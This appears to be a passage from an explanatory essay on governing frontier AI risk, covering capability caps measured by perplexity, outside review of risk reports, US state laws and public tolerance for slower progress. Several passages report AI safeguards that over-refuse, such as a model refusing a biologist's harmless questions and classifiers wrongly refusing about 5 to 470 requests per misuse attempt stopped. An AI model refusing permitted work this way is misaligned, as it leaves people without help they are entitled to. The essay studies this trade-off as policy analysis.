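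Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and that companies must improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. He also warned that large technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

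A company leader who asks for regulation may be admitting a real weakness, or may want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Amodei notes that critics have accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators, but his motives matter less if someone else writes the rules.

### The proposal for shared limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. They presented the limits as a way to preserve human control while companies continue to build smarter AI. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

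A shared limit could solve the robot company's problem with its faster rival, because no company would lose customers by slowing down if they all had to. But Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, which leaves the tolerance for others to set.

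They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A lower score means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

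Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) offers to collaborate on shared measures and calls this one an excellent research tool, but he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

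The first and third drawbacks arise from how companies build models. A model first learns to predict text, then learns through reinforcement learning to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Perplexity measures only the result of the first stage. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its model more capable in the second stage without changing its perplexity score.

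Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much such a cap would slow progress. He compared reasoning models that anyone can download by their scores on a general capability index. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, and a year's improvement would take about 23 months.

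Ivanov isn't sure that the result transfers to those models, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into other methods. Progress might then be faster than he estimates. A cap on perplexity would therefore slow AI development without limiting how capable a model could eventually become, and a regulator would need to measure finished models too.

### Letting outsiders see the figures

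Outsiders can't check a calculation if they can't see the figures in it. British law deals with this partly by putting the burden of proof on the duty holder, which is likely to lose in court if it withholds its evidence. An AI company that publishes a vague risk report faces no similar penalty under its own policy.

Anthropic has committed to giving at least 200 employees the unredacted risk report, letting staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, and not using contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. It also commissions a yearly outside review, which covers whether it followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were right.

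Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report's reasoning only if the report covers its most advanced kind of model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. The trust can also ask for a review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. But they receive the report after the chief executive has approved it, up to a week after the board does, and then have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive five weeks after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review to an earlier stage.

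Both companies have given outsiders closer access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

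These assessors work by invitation and can't stop a release, whereas a British safety inspector can order dangerous work to stop. They also look for dangers, not for safeguards that restrict capability too much. If a model refuses a biologist's harmless questions, she has nobody inside the company to examine her complaint. To check whether a safeguard was disproportionate, the assessors would need data on refusals and lost performance as well as risk.

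### What governments have decided

American state law requires developers to disclose how they judge risk but leaves the judgement to them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and decide whether their safeguards are adequate. The law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It doesn't set an acceptable probability for such an incident. A company with a loose standard can comply by describing it accurately and following it.

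New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The bill legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts could then have developed a standard for unreasonable risk, as they did for British mines. The governor negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with disclosure duties similar to California's.

GovAI describes developers' own safety frameworks as a foundation for both laws and for the EU AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice, and said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). If the law mainly requires companies to write down what they already do, it makes their tolerances visible without making them stricter.

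An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how much risk the public should accept. It can also consider benefits that ONR excludes, such as national security. But Stanton reports that US federal AI legislation had largely stalled by November 2026, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

Governments also compete with one another, and a country that fears losing its lead is in much the same position as the robot company that fears losing its customers. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a single set of global standards for frontier AI. Hours earlier, at the same United Nations meeting, President Trump had said he would resist attempts to restrain superintelligence. The White House was wary of any measure that might help Chinese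 companies catch up.

In November, Burnham urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Governments may find that principle easier to accept than a numerical limit on risk, but to apply it they would still have to decide what probability of losing control is low enough and how much capability to give up to reach it. OpenAI has said it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

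### What the public would give up

Opinion polls suggest that many people would accept slower AI progress. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development. Stanton reports the view that voters used the 2026 midterm elections to express their unhappiness about AI.

Neither result can be used to set a tolerance. The Gallup question didn't specify how much slower AI would develop or how much safer it would become, so someone who would accept a one-month delay might refuse a ten-year delay. An election is even harder to interpret, because people vote on many issues at once and may dislike AI for reasons unrelated to safety, such as job losses.

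Researchers could more usefully ask people how many wrongful refusals they would accept to stop one attempt to get help with a weapon, in a study like those behind HSE's value for preventing a death. In the earlier example, Anthropic's 2025 classifiers wrongly refused about 5 requests for each attempt they stopped if attacks were common, and 470 if they were rare. The answers would suggest which of those rates the public considered worthwhile.

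A study of how much risk the public will tolerate would have to include people who don't use chatbots, since they may suffer from an attack but lose nothing when a chatbot refuses a request. It would also have to explain that most attempts at misuse would not have led to a disaster. People often find very small probabilities hard to judge, so a group that heard from experts and discussed the question for several days might give more considered answers than people polled by telephone.

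The exposed group differs from the general public more for some harms than for others. Delivery robots endanger the people on their routes, who could easily lose a city-wide vote to customers elsewhere. A pandemic would endanger almost everyone, so the voters in an election would more closely match the people at risk. But voters in one country can't speak for people in another, who would face the same pandemic.

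### Dividing the decision

One important advantage of the British arrangement for AI is that the developer has to do the calculation. Only the developer can easily find out that a classifier adds 1% to computing costs, or that another training method would preserve a model's reasoning. Having to prove that a further safeguard is disproportionate also gives the developer a reason to collect the evidence.

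The other parts fit less well. The United States has no equivalent of HSE that can demand a developer's calculation and reject it. Courts usually decide after someone has been hurt, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. British nuclear regulation is a closer model, because a nuclear operator needs a licence and the regulator's permission before it takes certain steps. Similarly, developers of the most dangerous AI models could need a regulator to accept their safety case before release.

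Choosing a disproportion factor requires less technical knowledge than doing the calculation. A government could set a factor of 3 and a money value for each kind of harm without knowing how a robot works. The company would then calculate that policy C is required, and an inspector could check its figures. If the company also chose the factor, it could justify almost any policy. A government that chose the policy directly might overlook C.

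Users could still choose among the remaining policies. A customer might prefer robots that come only in quiet hours, but she couldn't pay extra for one that speeds past a school. A chatbot's users could choose how blunt its answers are, while the filter on weapons stayed fixed. The people exposed to harm could take part when the government sets the factor. They could also propose precautions that the company had missed, as an injured worker can in a British court.

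Anthropic supports part of this arrangement, saying in its policy that the best approach is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and determine which arguments for safety are adequate. Until someone has that authority, a developer could publish the ratios for the last safeguard it adopted and the next one it refused, so outsiders could debate whether the implied factor was high enough.
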